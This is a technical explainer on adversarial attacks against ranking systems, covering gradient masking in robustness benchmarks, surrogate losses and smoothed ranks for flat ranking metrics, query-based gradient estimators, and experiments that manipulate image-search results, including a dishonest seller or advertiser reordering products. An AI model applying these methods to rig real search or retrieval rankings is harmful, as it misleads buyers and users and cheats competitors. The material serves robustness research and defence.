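RobustBench grew out of the AutoAttack leaderboard and still ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes three types of model that the standard test cannot judge reliably: models whose gradient is generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop to classify an image. AutoAttack also gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The organisers invite attacks designed for a particular model.

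Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on RobustBench, 98 of them in its main CIFAR-10 category, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The best of the 98 keeps 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their average. This suppression could hide gradients, so *MeanSparse* also introduces a version of PGD that tries to avoid changing the suppressed features. On a smaller network, this attack was stronger than ordinary 50-step PGD, but most of the method's benefit seems to have survived, since the paper still describes the remaining gain as significant.

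Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to AutoAttack, the standard test, for a different reason. It does not measure how far its result is from the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They built ensembles from a larger pool of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under the max norm and on 12 of 13 under a Euclidean limit. They also found that the ranking of models depends on the budget. When they moved away from RobustBench's usual budget, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under the max norm.

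Gradient masking can also appear in a network that has none of the usual warning signs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) put a small convolutional network with a skip connection in front of a classifier. Every operation was differentiable, yet PGD and all the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including FAB, had great difficulty with some of these models. Square Attack could still find adversarial examples. An ensemble that picks at random among several such models defeated Square Attack as well, and AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks. When an attack failed, there were still adversarial examples within the budget, but following the gradient of the attack's loss did not lead to them.

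## Why a ranking metric has no useful gradient

A ranking metric depends on the scores only through their order, and a small enough change to the pixels leaves that order unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero even in exact arithmetic, so rescaling the scores does not help an attacker who runs PGD directly on the metric. If a confident classifier makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, an attacker can recover it by rescaling the logits or switching to another loss.

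### Four ranking metrics on three items

Suppose a ranker scores item A 2.0, B 1.5 and C 1.0, and sorts them from highest to lowest.

An item's rank is one more than the number of items with higher scores. Write H for the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Then

rank(i) = 1 + Σ H(sⱼ − sᵢ), summing over the other items j.

Top-k membership is 1 if the item's rank is k or better and 0 otherwise. A classifier's accuracy on one image is the top-1 membership of the true class, so accuracy has no useful gradient either. Cross-entropy is one way around this problem.

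Kendall's τ compares two orderings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that both orderings arrange the same way, minus the number they arrange oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Three items form three pairs, so without ties τ can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) scores a ranked list of search results that have relevance labels. An item with label l contributes (2ˡ − 1) / log(1 + position). The metric adds these contributions down to some cutoff and divides by the largest total any order could reach, so a perfectly ordered list scores 1.

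In the table, the scores of A and B stay fixed while C's score rises. The desired order is A, B, C, with relevance labels 2, 1 and 0.

| C's score | Order | C's rank | C's top-2 membership | τ | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | A, B, C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 1.5 and 2.0 | A, C, B | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.964 |
| Above 2.0 | C, A, B | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0.659 |

In the middle row, A contributes 3 in first position and B contributes 1/2 in third, using base-2 logarithms. Dividing their total of 3.5 by the best possible total of 3.63 gives 0.964.

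Raising C from 1.0 to 1.4 changes nothing in the table, but four columns jump when C passes 1.5. The slope of each metric is therefore zero inside a row and undefined at the boundary between two rows. By the chain rule, a metric's gradient with respect to the pixels is the sum, over all items, of the metric's slope with respect to each item's score multiplied by the gradient of that score. The scores have useful gradients, but each is multiplied by a slope of zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

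*Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) described this problem for training search engines, where the usual quality measures are flat or discontinuous everywhere in the scores. *ScoreStop* (2026) locates NDCG's jumps on the planes where two scores are equal. For three items, three such planes divide the space of scores into six regions, one for each order. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders. Some crossings leave a metric unchanged, as when two items with the same label swap places under NDCG, or when C passed A without changing C's top-2 membership.

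*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the ranks, which are piecewise constant, from the sorted values, which can still have a useful gradient. The second-highest score in a list is a continuous function of the scores, and its gradient is that of whichever item holds second place. An attacker can use this gradient, for example to push an item's score past the current second place.

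### Discrete inputs and written lists

A ranker can resist gradient attacks for two other reasons that people easily confuse with the flat metric, because all three involve something discrete.

PGD is hard to apply when the input consists of tokens, the words or word pieces that a text model reads. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who push a document up the search results by replacing words with synonyms. They may change only a limited share of the words, so a 5 percent budget allows ten replacements in a 200-word document. The score the attacker wants to raise is a smooth output of the network, but no word lies a small step of α away from another. A PGD step therefore lands between words, and the attacker has to search over actual replacements.

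A model may also write the order out as text. A language model asked to rank ten documents can produce their labels one after another, without scoring or sorting the documents. The probabilities of the next token vary smoothly with the model's internal inputs, but the written text changes abruptly when a different token becomes the most likely. The attacker can still raise the probability of a chosen list, which also varies smoothly.

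In image search, the flat metric is the only obstacle, because pixels vary almost continuously and the engine computes a score for every item. An attacker who sees only a text ranker's list can also face discrete inputs and hidden scores.

### Losses on the scores

Because the metric is flat, one option is to optimise a surrogate loss instead, which is a smooth function of the scores that tends to fall as the order improves.

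The simplest looks at pairs. Image search usually ranks by distance, with the closest item first. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) break a wanted order into one inequality per pair and add up the violations:

loss = Σ max(0, dᵢ − dⱼ), over all pairs in which i should come before j.

This is a summed hinge loss, in which only pairs in the wrong order contribute, each by the difference between its distances. The gradient pulls the item that should come first closer and pushes the other away. Five items need 10 inequalities and 25 items need 300, and one backward pass can handle them all. Training losses for such rankers usually add a margin γ inside the maximum, so a pair keeps contributing until the gap is at least γ. Zhou and colleagues leave the margin out of their attack loss.

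Burges and colleagues started from RankNet, which replaces the hinge with a smooth loss, log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)), where item i should score higher than item j. This loss never reaches zero, so every pair keeps some influence on the gradient.

Burges and colleagues warned that lowering a pairwise loss can worsen the metric it stands in for. Suppose a query returns ten documents, two of them relevant, and the user only cares whether the top result is relevant. With the relevant documents in positions 1 and 10, the user is satisfied, but there are eight wrong pairs because eight irrelevant documents sit above the second relevant one. Moving the relevant documents to positions 2 and 3 leaves only two wrong pairs, a large improvement by the pairwise training objective, but makes the top result irrelevant.

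Their remedy, LambdaRank, sorts the items and then sets the gradient directly, without writing down a loss. It multiplies each pair's RankNet gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two items would cause. In the bottom row of the table above, where the order is C, A, B, swapping C with A would raise NDCG by 0.305 and swapping C with B would raise it by 0.138, so the C–A pair gets more than twice the weight. LambdaRank reached higher NDCG than RankNet on a web search dataset and an artificial one, while on a small set of company searches the difference was within the error bars.

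A gradient built this way need not be the gradient of any function. Burges and colleagues show that a corresponding loss exists only if, for every pair of items j and k, the gradient component for j changes with k's score at the same rate as the component for k changes with j's score. Auto-PGD uses a loss value to decide when to halve its step size, so an attacker without such a loss would need to track another quantity.

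A softmax loss is computed over the whole list at once. It is the classifier's cross-entropy, with the items' scores as the logits and the item that should be on top as the true class. An attacker who wants a full order can sum this loss over positions, comparing the first item with all the others, the second with those that remain, and so on.

Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?*, state the main theoretical guarantee for this loss. When labels are either relevant or irrelevant, the softmax loss is consistent with unnormalised NDCG, meaning that a model that minimises the expected loss also produces the best order. This guarantee is much less useful to an attacker, because it assumes a learner who can choose any scores, while the attacker can reach only the scores that some image inside the box produces.

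### Smooth ranks

Another kind of surrogate keeps the metric and smooths the ranks inside it. The formula for rank is a sum of steps, so replacing each step with an S-shaped curve gives a soft rank that varies continuously:

soft rank(i) = 1 + Σ S((sⱼ − sᵢ)/w), with S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The width w controls how gradual the steps are. *LapSum* (Struski, Bednarczyk et al., 2025) builds ranks, sorted lists and top-k membership on the same idea with a different S-shaped curve, and proves that its soft ranks approach the true ones as the width shrinks to zero. In the original example, where the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, C's true rank is 3 and the logistic curve gives the following.

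| Width w | Soft rank of C | Fall in C's soft rank per unit of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The narrowest width reproduces the rank almost perfectly, but its gradient nearly vanishes, as with an overconfident classifier. The width therefore has to be comparable to the score gaps the attacker wants to close, and those gaps change during the run.

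Blondel and colleagues smooth the ranks differently. For three items, the six possible lists of ranks, from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1), are the corners of a hexagon. Ranking picks the corner that best matches the scores, and a small change in the scores can make the choice jump to another corner. They add a penalty of strength ε (a different ε from the perturbation budget) to this choice, so the answer can move continuously along the edges and through the interior of the hexagon. The computation takes little longer than an ordinary sort.

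This method can still give an attacker a zero gradient. With the quadratic penalty, the soft ranks equal the true ranks whenever neighbouring scores differ by at least ε. Inside that region they are constant and the gradient is exactly zero, so an attacker trying to close a large gap gets no usable gradient until ε is larger than the gap. In the paper's example, scores of 2.9, 0.1 and 1.2 with ε = 1 have soft ranks of exactly 1, 3 and 2.

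Once the ranks are soft, the metric can be made differentiable too. Sorting a list is the same as multiplying it by a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that shows which item goes in which position. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, replaces the zeros and ones with probabilities, so each position holds a weighted mixture of the items' relevance and NDCG becomes differentiable. For top-k membership, LapSum finds a threshold at which the soft memberships add up to exactly k. *Fast LapSum* (2026) makes this fast enough for lists of a million scores. An attacker might need that speed to get an item into the top ten of a large catalogue, but not to reorder a handful of items.

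Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) collected many of these replacements in two libraries, *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, because standard automatic differentiation tools still return zero gradients for operations such as rounding, comparison and top-k selection. The libraries also support straight-through estimation, which uses the true function in the forward pass and the soft one in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did to get past rounding defences.

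Paulus and colleagues point out an easy mistake with the straight-through estimator. Suppose an attacker wants both A and B in the top two and multiplies their memberships together, applying the estimator to each one separately. The product rule multiplies the gradient of each item's membership by the true value of the other's. If both items are currently outside the top two, both values are 0 and the gradient vanishes again. Applying the estimator to the whole product avoids this.

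### Averaging the metric over random changes

The other way to handle the flat metric is to keep it and average it over random changes to the input. Near a point where two scores cross, the share of changed inputs on each side of the crossing varies smoothly as the input moves. The gradient of this average can be written using only values of the metric.

1. Let F(x) be the metric for the image x, and let u be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per pixel. The averaged metric is M(x) = E[F(x + σu)], where E means the average over all draws of u and σ sets the size of the noise.
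2. Write z for the noisy image x + σu. Then M(x) = ∫ F(z) p(z) dz, where p is the normal density centred on x. The image x now appears only in p, so nobody has to differentiate F.
3. The density is proportional to exp(−|z − x|²/(2σ²)). Its gradient with respect to x is p(z)(z − x)/σ², which equals p(z)u/σ.
4. Substituting this into the integral gives ∇M(x) = E[F(x + σu) u]/σ.

The derivation never uses the smoothness of F, so it holds for a metric made entirely of jumps. Since −u is as likely as u, the attacker can also evaluate the metric on both sides of the image:

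∇M(x) = E[(F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)) u]/(2σ).

A pair that crosses nothing now contributes exactly zero. The one-sided formula would add noise even where the metric is constant.

In the three-item example with C's score at 1.4, suppose the noise acts on that score alone, with σ = 0.1. A draw of u = 0.5 moves C to 1.45 and 1.35, both below B, so the difference in Kendall's τ is zero. A draw of u = 1.2 moves C to 1.52 and 1.28. Kendall's τ is 1/3 at the first value and 1 at the second, so this pair contributes (−2/3)(1.2)/0.2 = −4. The average over all draws is about −1.6, and the attacker can use its sign to decide which way to move C. With σ = 0.02, B's score is five standard deviations away. Only about one pair in 1.7 million crosses it, so the estimate will almost always be zero.

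This estimator belongs to natural evolution strategies (NES). Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used it in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* to run PGD on models whose gradients they could not compute, taking the sign of the estimate at each step. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, they made an ImageNet classifier assign 99.2 percent of images to a chosen wrong class, using a median of 11,550 queries.

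They also attacked the classifier when it returned only an ordered list of k labels, without probabilities. They scored an image by how high the target label appeared in the list. This score is a ranking metric and changes in jumps, so they averaged it over random changes to the image within a small box. When only the top label was visible, the attack still succeeded on 90 percent of images, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million. The two attacks also start from different images, so the missing probabilities may not account for the whole increase.

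Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall introduced and later surveyed in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, looks almost the same. It changes every pixel by +c or −c at random, measures F on both sides and computes

(F(x + cΔ) − F(x − cΔ)) / (2c) · Δ, where Δ is the list of random signs.

Two evaluations give an estimate for every pixel, whereas changing one pixel at a time would take two evaluations per pixel. The identity above does not quite cover SPSA, because random signs have no smooth density to differentiate, and SPSA's standard theory assumes that F is smooth. Even on a metric with jumps, the average estimate for pixel i is the change in the metric when that pixel's shift goes from −c to +c, averaged over random changes to all the other pixels and divided by 2c. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018),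 in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stress that such methods respond to changes of finite size. They used SPSA on the classifier's margin loss to break several defences that had withstood gradient attacks.

The jumps in a ranking metric make its gradient hard to estimate, even when the metric is averaged over many queries. In *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, Yue and Burges (2007) trained a search ranker by applying SPSA directly to NDCG. Averaged over 10,000 queries, NDCG looked fairly smooth at a large scale but still had many small jumps, and SPSA needs a step larger than those jumps. The ranker reached an NDCG of 0.677 on the top ten results, against 0.707 for LambdaRank. An attacker with one query image has a single list and cannot average over queries, so all of the smoothing has to come from the noise.

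Random pixel noise is also a weak way to find a change that swaps two items in the ranking. If the gap between their scores is linear in the pixels, with gradient v, a sign step of size ε changes the gap by ε times the L1 norm of v, while random noise of size ε per pixel typically changes it by ε times the Euclidean norm. For a 224 by 224 colour image whose 150,528 values all affect the gap equally, the sign step's change is about 388 times as large. A single sign step could therefore swap two items that never swap in any noisy sample. Noise is more likely to work on lists where some scores are nearly tied, because small changes then swap items often.

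A white-box attacker can avoid running the network once per noise sample by adding the noise to the scores and using ordinary backpropagation from the scores to the pixels. Each sample then requires only a sort. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) develops this method for any operation that picks the best of a finite set of options, including ranking.

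If independent normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to the scores, item j outranks item i with probability Φ((sⱼ − sᵢ)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The expected rank of item i is one plus the sum of these probabilities over all other items, which is the soft rank formula with a different S-shaped curve. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) notes that the earliest soft ranks were expected ranks under normal noise. Averaging over noise in the scores is therefore the same operation as smoothing the steps.

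### A lower loss with a worse order

A surrogate loss is useful to an attacker only if lowering it improves the order, and it can fail to do so with as few as three items. Suppose the attacker wants A, B, C in order of increasing distance. The table compares five sets of distances under three losses. The softmax column gives the repeated softmax loss over the list, with minus the distance as the score.

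| Distances of A, B, C | Resulting order | τ | Hinge, no margin | Hinge, margin 0.05 | Softmax over the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 | C, B, A | −1 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 | C, A, B | −1/3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | All tied | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.79 |
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.50 | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 |

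In the first row every pair is wrong, by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, so the hinge loss is 0.04. In the second row A and B are in the right order, but the other two pairs are wrong by 0.10 and 0.20, so the loss is 0.30. All three losses are lower for the completely reversed order because they depend on the size of each violation, while τ only counts violations.

The preference for the first row makes some sense if the search can continue, because moving A and C by just over 0.01 each from there gives the wanted order. From the second row, B and C have to move by about 0.10. But a run that stops at the first row ends with the worst possible order, even though its loss is close to zero.

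The third row is a more serious problem for the hinge loss without a margin. Its distances are all equal and so give no order, yet its loss is the lowest possible, the same as for the two correct rows below it. The ranker will break the ties arbitrarily, perhaps by position in the database. An attacker who minimises the loss perfectly may therefore end with a tie, and rounding the image to whole pixel values can then decide the result.

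A margin of γ fixes this, because any pair that is tied or in the wrong order then contributes at least γ to the loss. If the total loss is below γ, every pair must be in the right order. A correct order can still have a loss above the margin, as in the fourth row, where the loss is 0.11 and the margin is 0.05. Similarly, a softmax loss below log 2, or about 0.69, guarantees the correct order, because each item in turn has more than half of the probability among those that remain. None of the rows has a softmax loss close to this threshold, because the distances differ so little. Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves the order unchanged and reduces the last row's softmax loss to 0.27.

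Every global minimum of the hinge loss gives the wanted order if the loss includes the margin γ and some image inside the box produces that order with every gap at least γ. The lowest possible loss is then zero, and only images with the wanted order reach it. PGD can still miss these images by stopping at a local minimum, as it can on a classifier.

The attacker's target order may also be impossible. Zhou and colleagues give the example of three items whose embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the ranker compares images, lie on a straight line. The middle item can never be the farthest from the query, so no attack can rank it last of the three. They write that their method then still satisfies as many of the inequalities as possible, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

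Three items lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the query is 10 units from the line, and the target ranking, nearest first, is the items at 0, 2 and 1. When the query is opposite 0, its distances to the items at 0, 1 and 2 are 10.00, 10.05 and 10.20. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so τ is 1/3, the best achievable here, and the hinge loss is 0.15. When the query is opposite 1.01, the distances are 10.051, 10.000 and 10.049. Every pair is in the wrong order and τ drops to −1, but the loss falls to 0.10.

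An attacker who has the scores can compute τ at every step in almost no time. The attacker can then follow the gradient of the surrogate loss but keep the image with the best τ instead of the lowest loss, so that the run doesn't discard a better order it has already found.

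## Moving and reordering items in image search

An image search engine does the discrete part of its work last. A neural network turns every image into an embedding, and it places similar images close together. The engine computes the embeddings of its catalogue once and stores them. When someone submits a photograph as a query, the engine embeds that too, measures its distance to every stored embedding and sorts the catalogue from nearest to farthest. The distance between a query q and an item c is

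d(q, c) = ‖f(q) − f(c)‖,

where f is the network. Many engines also scale each embedding to length 1, and sorting by distance then gives the same order as sorting by cosine similarity.

The distances vary smoothly with the pixels, which makes PGD very good at moving one item up or down the list. It is much less reliable at putting several items in a chosen order.

### Raising and lowering one item

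Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, consider two attackers. A dishonest seller can alter a product photograph in the catalogue to raise their own item's rank or lower a competitor's. Someone who intercepts queries, such as a malicious advertising company, can alter the query photograph to raise or lower the rank of other people's products.

To raise item c for query q, the attacker wants c to be nearer than every other item x. That is one inequality per item, and the loss adds up the violations:

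loss = Σ max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x)), over all other items x.

The attacker swaps the two distances to move the item down the ranking. An attacker who alters the query uses the same formulas but differentiates with respect to the query's pixels.

When the attacker alters the item c itself, every other embedding stays fixed, so the loss and the rank change only with the distance d(q, c). Lowering the loss therefore brings c closer to the query, which never worsens its rank. The slope of the loss with respect to d(q, c) is the number of items still ahead of c, so the pixel gradient is that number times the gradient of the distance. Taking the sign of the gradient removes this factor. Until c reaches first place, PGD on this loss therefore takes the same steps as it would to minimise the distance, which is an ordinary smooth objective.

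With several queries, the gradient is the sum of one such term per query, and the queries for which the item ranks worst get the most weight. These terms can conflict. For example, if two queries are 1 unit apart, no item can be less than 0.5 units from both.

Zhou and colleagues set the PGD step size to a tenth of the budget, but never below 1/255 or above 0.01, and took between 10 and 30 steps from the original image. The table gives their results for one item and one query. Ranks are percentages of the catalogue, from 0 at the top to 100 at the bottom. They chose the items to raise at random, so these started at about 50 percent on average, and chose the items to lower from the top 1 percent. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, and Stanford Online Products (SOP) contains photographs of goods sold on eBay.

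| Dataset | Budget (scale 0 to 1) | Raise, altering the item | Lower, altering the item | Raise, altering the query | Lower, altering the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 50 | 2.1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 44.6 | 3.4 | 45.2 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.1 | 93.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 36.6 | 5.6 | 39.4 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3.7 | 87.2 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
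| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| SOP | 0.01 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 4.8 | 54.9 |
| SOP | 0.03 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 68.1 |
| SOP | 0.06 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 73.8 |

On SOP, a change of about 2.5 levels out of 255 moves a product photograph from the middle of the catalogue to the top, or from the top to the bottom. A similar effect on MNIST takes a change thirty times as large. This is probably partly because the gain from a sign step grows with the number of pixel values, and an MNIST image has only 784. The MNIST network also had only three layers.

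The percentages make the attack look slightly more effective than it is. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so 2.1 percent is roughly position 210, several pages into the search results. However, the MNIST figures at 0.3 may understate what PGD can do, because 30 steps of 0.01 add up to exactly 0.3, so a pixel can reach the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

Raising an item is harder with more queries. On MNIST at the largest perturbation budget, the attack moved the item to 2.1 percent from the top of the ranking for one query, but only to 17.9 percent on average for ten. Lowering an item worked almost as well with ten queries (92.9 percent) as with one (93.9 percent), because the ten queries all came from the item's close neighbours, and moving the item in one direction takes it away from all of them.

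### Keeping the rest of the list plausible

Altering a query changes its distance to every item in the catalogue, while altering an item changes only that item's distance to the query. An altered photograph of a lamp might return shelves and toasters, and a user would notice. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a weighted term to the attack objective, meant to keep the five most relevant other items near the top.

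The results depend heavily on the weight. On MNIST with no such term, PGD moved the chosen item down the ranking from 0.5 to 94.1 percent, but the five companions also fell, to 89.4 percent, because the attack had moved the query to another part of the embedding space. With a weight of 100, the companions stayed at 1.6 percent, but the chosen item fell only to 8.6 percent. This trade-off explains the weak figures in the last column of the table, which measure a harder goal than the others do.

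In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues extended the work to five datasets, using 32 PGD steps and networks that produce 512 numbers per image. They also tested a simple version of the lowering attack, which alters the query only to push the best match out of the top four. It succeeded essentially every time on all five undefended networks. On the networks with their strongest defence, the best match stayed in the top four for at most 15.3 percent of queries under this attack.

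Newer and much larger networks have done no better without a defence. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two models that locate a camera by finding the most similar photograph in a database of known places. The attacker alters only the camera image and tries to rank a wrong place first. Before the attack, the models ranked a correct place first for 68.9 to 93.7 percent of queries, depending on the model and the test set. PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 1/255 reduced this to zero on all four test sets for one model and to at most 0.2 percent for the other.

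Kira and colleagues' objective is the distance to the nearest correct photograph minus the distance to the nearest wrong one, plus a margin of 0.1. They deliberately left off the max(0, …) that would make it a hinge loss. When the correct photograph is closer by more than the margin, a hinge loss is flat at zero, so PGD would never start on the queries that the model answers most confidently. The 2020 lowering loss mostly avoids this problem because it sums over every item, and the items ranked behind the chosen one keep contributing until it is last.

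Kira and colleagues then trained both models to resist the attack and checked on one of them whether PGD still measured robustness accurately. At 4/255, a 100-step attack with an adaptive step size came within 0.4 points of 20-step PGD on every test set. On the one test set where they tried 500 steps and three restarts, neither changed the result. They did not run a gradient-free attack on the trained models, so gradient masking remains possible, though a budget of about 32/255 reduced recall to zero, as it should.

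### The Order Attack

An attacker may care less about items' ranks in the whole catalogue than about their order relative to each other. In the Order Attack, Zhou and colleagues take the engine's current top 5, 10 or 25 items, choose a random order for them, and alter the query so that the engine returns them in that order. The motive is commercial, since buyers click on the items they see first, and swapping a few neighbours at the top can shift sales without making the results look odd.

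The loss sums a hinge without a margin over pairs, then adds a weighted term that keeps the chosen items ahead of the rest of the catalogue. PGD takes 24 steps of 1/255, enough to use the full budget from the original image for every budget up to 16/255. The run has no random start, because Zhou and colleagues found that a random first perturbation moves the query away from its neighbours. The attack then has to spend its steps moving the query back, and it may get stuck.

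The reported measures are Kendall's τ between the wanted and actual order, averaged over 10,000 trials, and the mean rank of the chosen items, counted from zero. For an unmodified query, τ averages 0 because the wanted order is random, and the mean rank is 2 for five items, 4.5 for ten and 12 for 25.

| Dataset | Items | τ at 2/255 | τ at 4/255 | τ at 8/255 | τ at 16/255 | Mean rank at 2/255 | Mean rank at 16/255 |
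|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.286 | 0.412 | 0.548 | 0.599 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.184 | 0.282 | 0.362 | 0.399 | 7.4 | 17.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25 | 0.063 | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.149 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| SOP | 5 | 0.396 | 0.448 | 0.476 | 0.481 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| SOP | 10 | 0.263 | 0.348 | 0.387 | 0.398 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| SOP | 25 | 0.125 | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.200 | 31.2 | 25.4 |

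The share of pairs in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, so the best result in the table, 0.599, means about 80 percent of pairs are correctly ordered. A τ of 0.149 means about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for an untouched query. On SOP, PGD orders only about 70 percent of the pairs among five neighbours correctly, even with a budget that lets it move one item through nearly the whole catalogue.

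Much of the shortfall on SOP comes from the term that keeps the items near the top. Zhou and colleagues varied its weight for five items at a stated budget of 4/255.

| Weight of the top-keeping term | Fashion-MNIST τ | Fashion-MNIST mean rank | SOP τ | SOP mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.561 | 27.2 | 0.932 | 973.9 |
| 1 | 0.451 | 18.3 | 0.640 | 48.1 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 9.1 | 0.634 | 22.4 |
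| 100 | 0.274 | 4.9 | 0.596 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 3.2 | 0.448 | 4.9 |

The main experiments use a weight of 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 on SOP. Without the weighted term, PGD orders the five SOP items almost perfectly, but they end up about a thousand places down the list. That is of little use to an attacker, but it shows that the hinge loss and signed steps can produce a chosen order when nothing else constrains them. With a weight of 100, τ on SOP is 0.596 and the items still have a mean rank of 7.5, so the main table somewhat understates the attack for anyone who can tolerate a few places of drift.

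The paper gives inconsistent budgets for the zero-weight SOP result, a mean rank of 973.9. Its appendix, which repeats the experiment at every budget, reports that rank at 2/255 and a mean rank of 1,780.1 at 4/255, so one of the two labels must be wrong. Both ranks are far below the results a user would normally see.

### Orders that no query can produce

Sometimes the wanted order does not exist, as with the three items at 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line. Let the query lie at position t along that line and at a distance h to the side of it. The squared distances are

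t² + h², (t − 1)² + h² and (t − 2)² + h².

The sideways distance adds the same h² to all three squared distances, so it never affects the order. For the order 0, 2, 1, the item at 1 must be the farthest. It is farther than the item at 0 only if t is below 1/2, and farther than the item at 2 only if t is above 3/2. No t satisfies both conditions, so this order is impossible.

| Query position t | Order, nearest first |
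|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Above 1.5 | 2, 1, 0 |

No query can produce two of the six orders, (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1), and the best τ a query can reach for either is 1/3. If the attacker draws the target order at random, a perfect attack averages (4 × 1 + 2 × 1/3)/6, or about 0.78. This is why Zhou and colleagues report τ instead of a success rate.

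Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the general picture. For any two items, the plane halfway between them separates the queries that are closer to one from those closer to the other. All these planes together cut the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one order. With n items in d dimensions, in general position (no accidental alignments), the number of cells Q follows the rule

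Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) · Q(n − 1, d − 1), starting from Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1.

Five items can be ordered in 120 ways. Queries can produce 11 of these orders when the embeddings lie on a line, and 46 when they lie in a plane. For n items in general position, queries can produce every order once the embeddings have at least n − 1 dimensions. An engine with 512-dimensional embeddings can therefore, in principle, return any 25 such items in any order.

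A cell can exist but be too far away to reach. If the middle item moves 0.1 to one side of the line, the order 0, 2, 1 gains a cell, but it begins 4.95 units away on the opposite side, about two and a half times the distance between the outer items. A query that started among the three would have to move that far, and in a full catalogue it would pass many other items on the way. The large mean ranks of the unconstrained attack on SOP seem to come from queries moving far away like this, although the experiments do not show the geometry directly.

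Scaling the embeddings to length 1 changes the example slightly, because three separate points on a sphere never lie on a straight line. But if they are evenly spaced along an arc, the middle one can be the farthest from the query only when its cosine similarity to the query is negative. Such an item is unlikely to appear near the top of a list.

Exact copies are a simpler obstacle to reordering. Zhou and colleagues tested the image search of the Chinese retailer JD, where different sellers often reuse the same product picture. When the query was a photograph of a machine-learning textbook, the items ranked 22 to 50 all had the same score. Altering the query changes the scores of identical embeddings by the same amount, so no perturbation of the query can reorder them.

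Limits of this kind also apply to which items can appear together at the top. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the number of dimensions that an engine needs if every possible set of k items is to be the top k for some query. For unit-length embeddings and a score gap of 2γ between the items in the set and those outside it, the bound is

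d ≥ log(number of k-item sets) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For a gap of 0.2, a million items and sets of ten, the bound requires at least 52 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 it requires 3,296, more than many engines use. The real requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues optimised the embeddings directly, without a network, 100 items needed more than 18 dimensions before every pair could be the top two results, while the bound requires only 4. An attacker who wants a particular set of results from a large catalogue may therefore find that no image can produce it.

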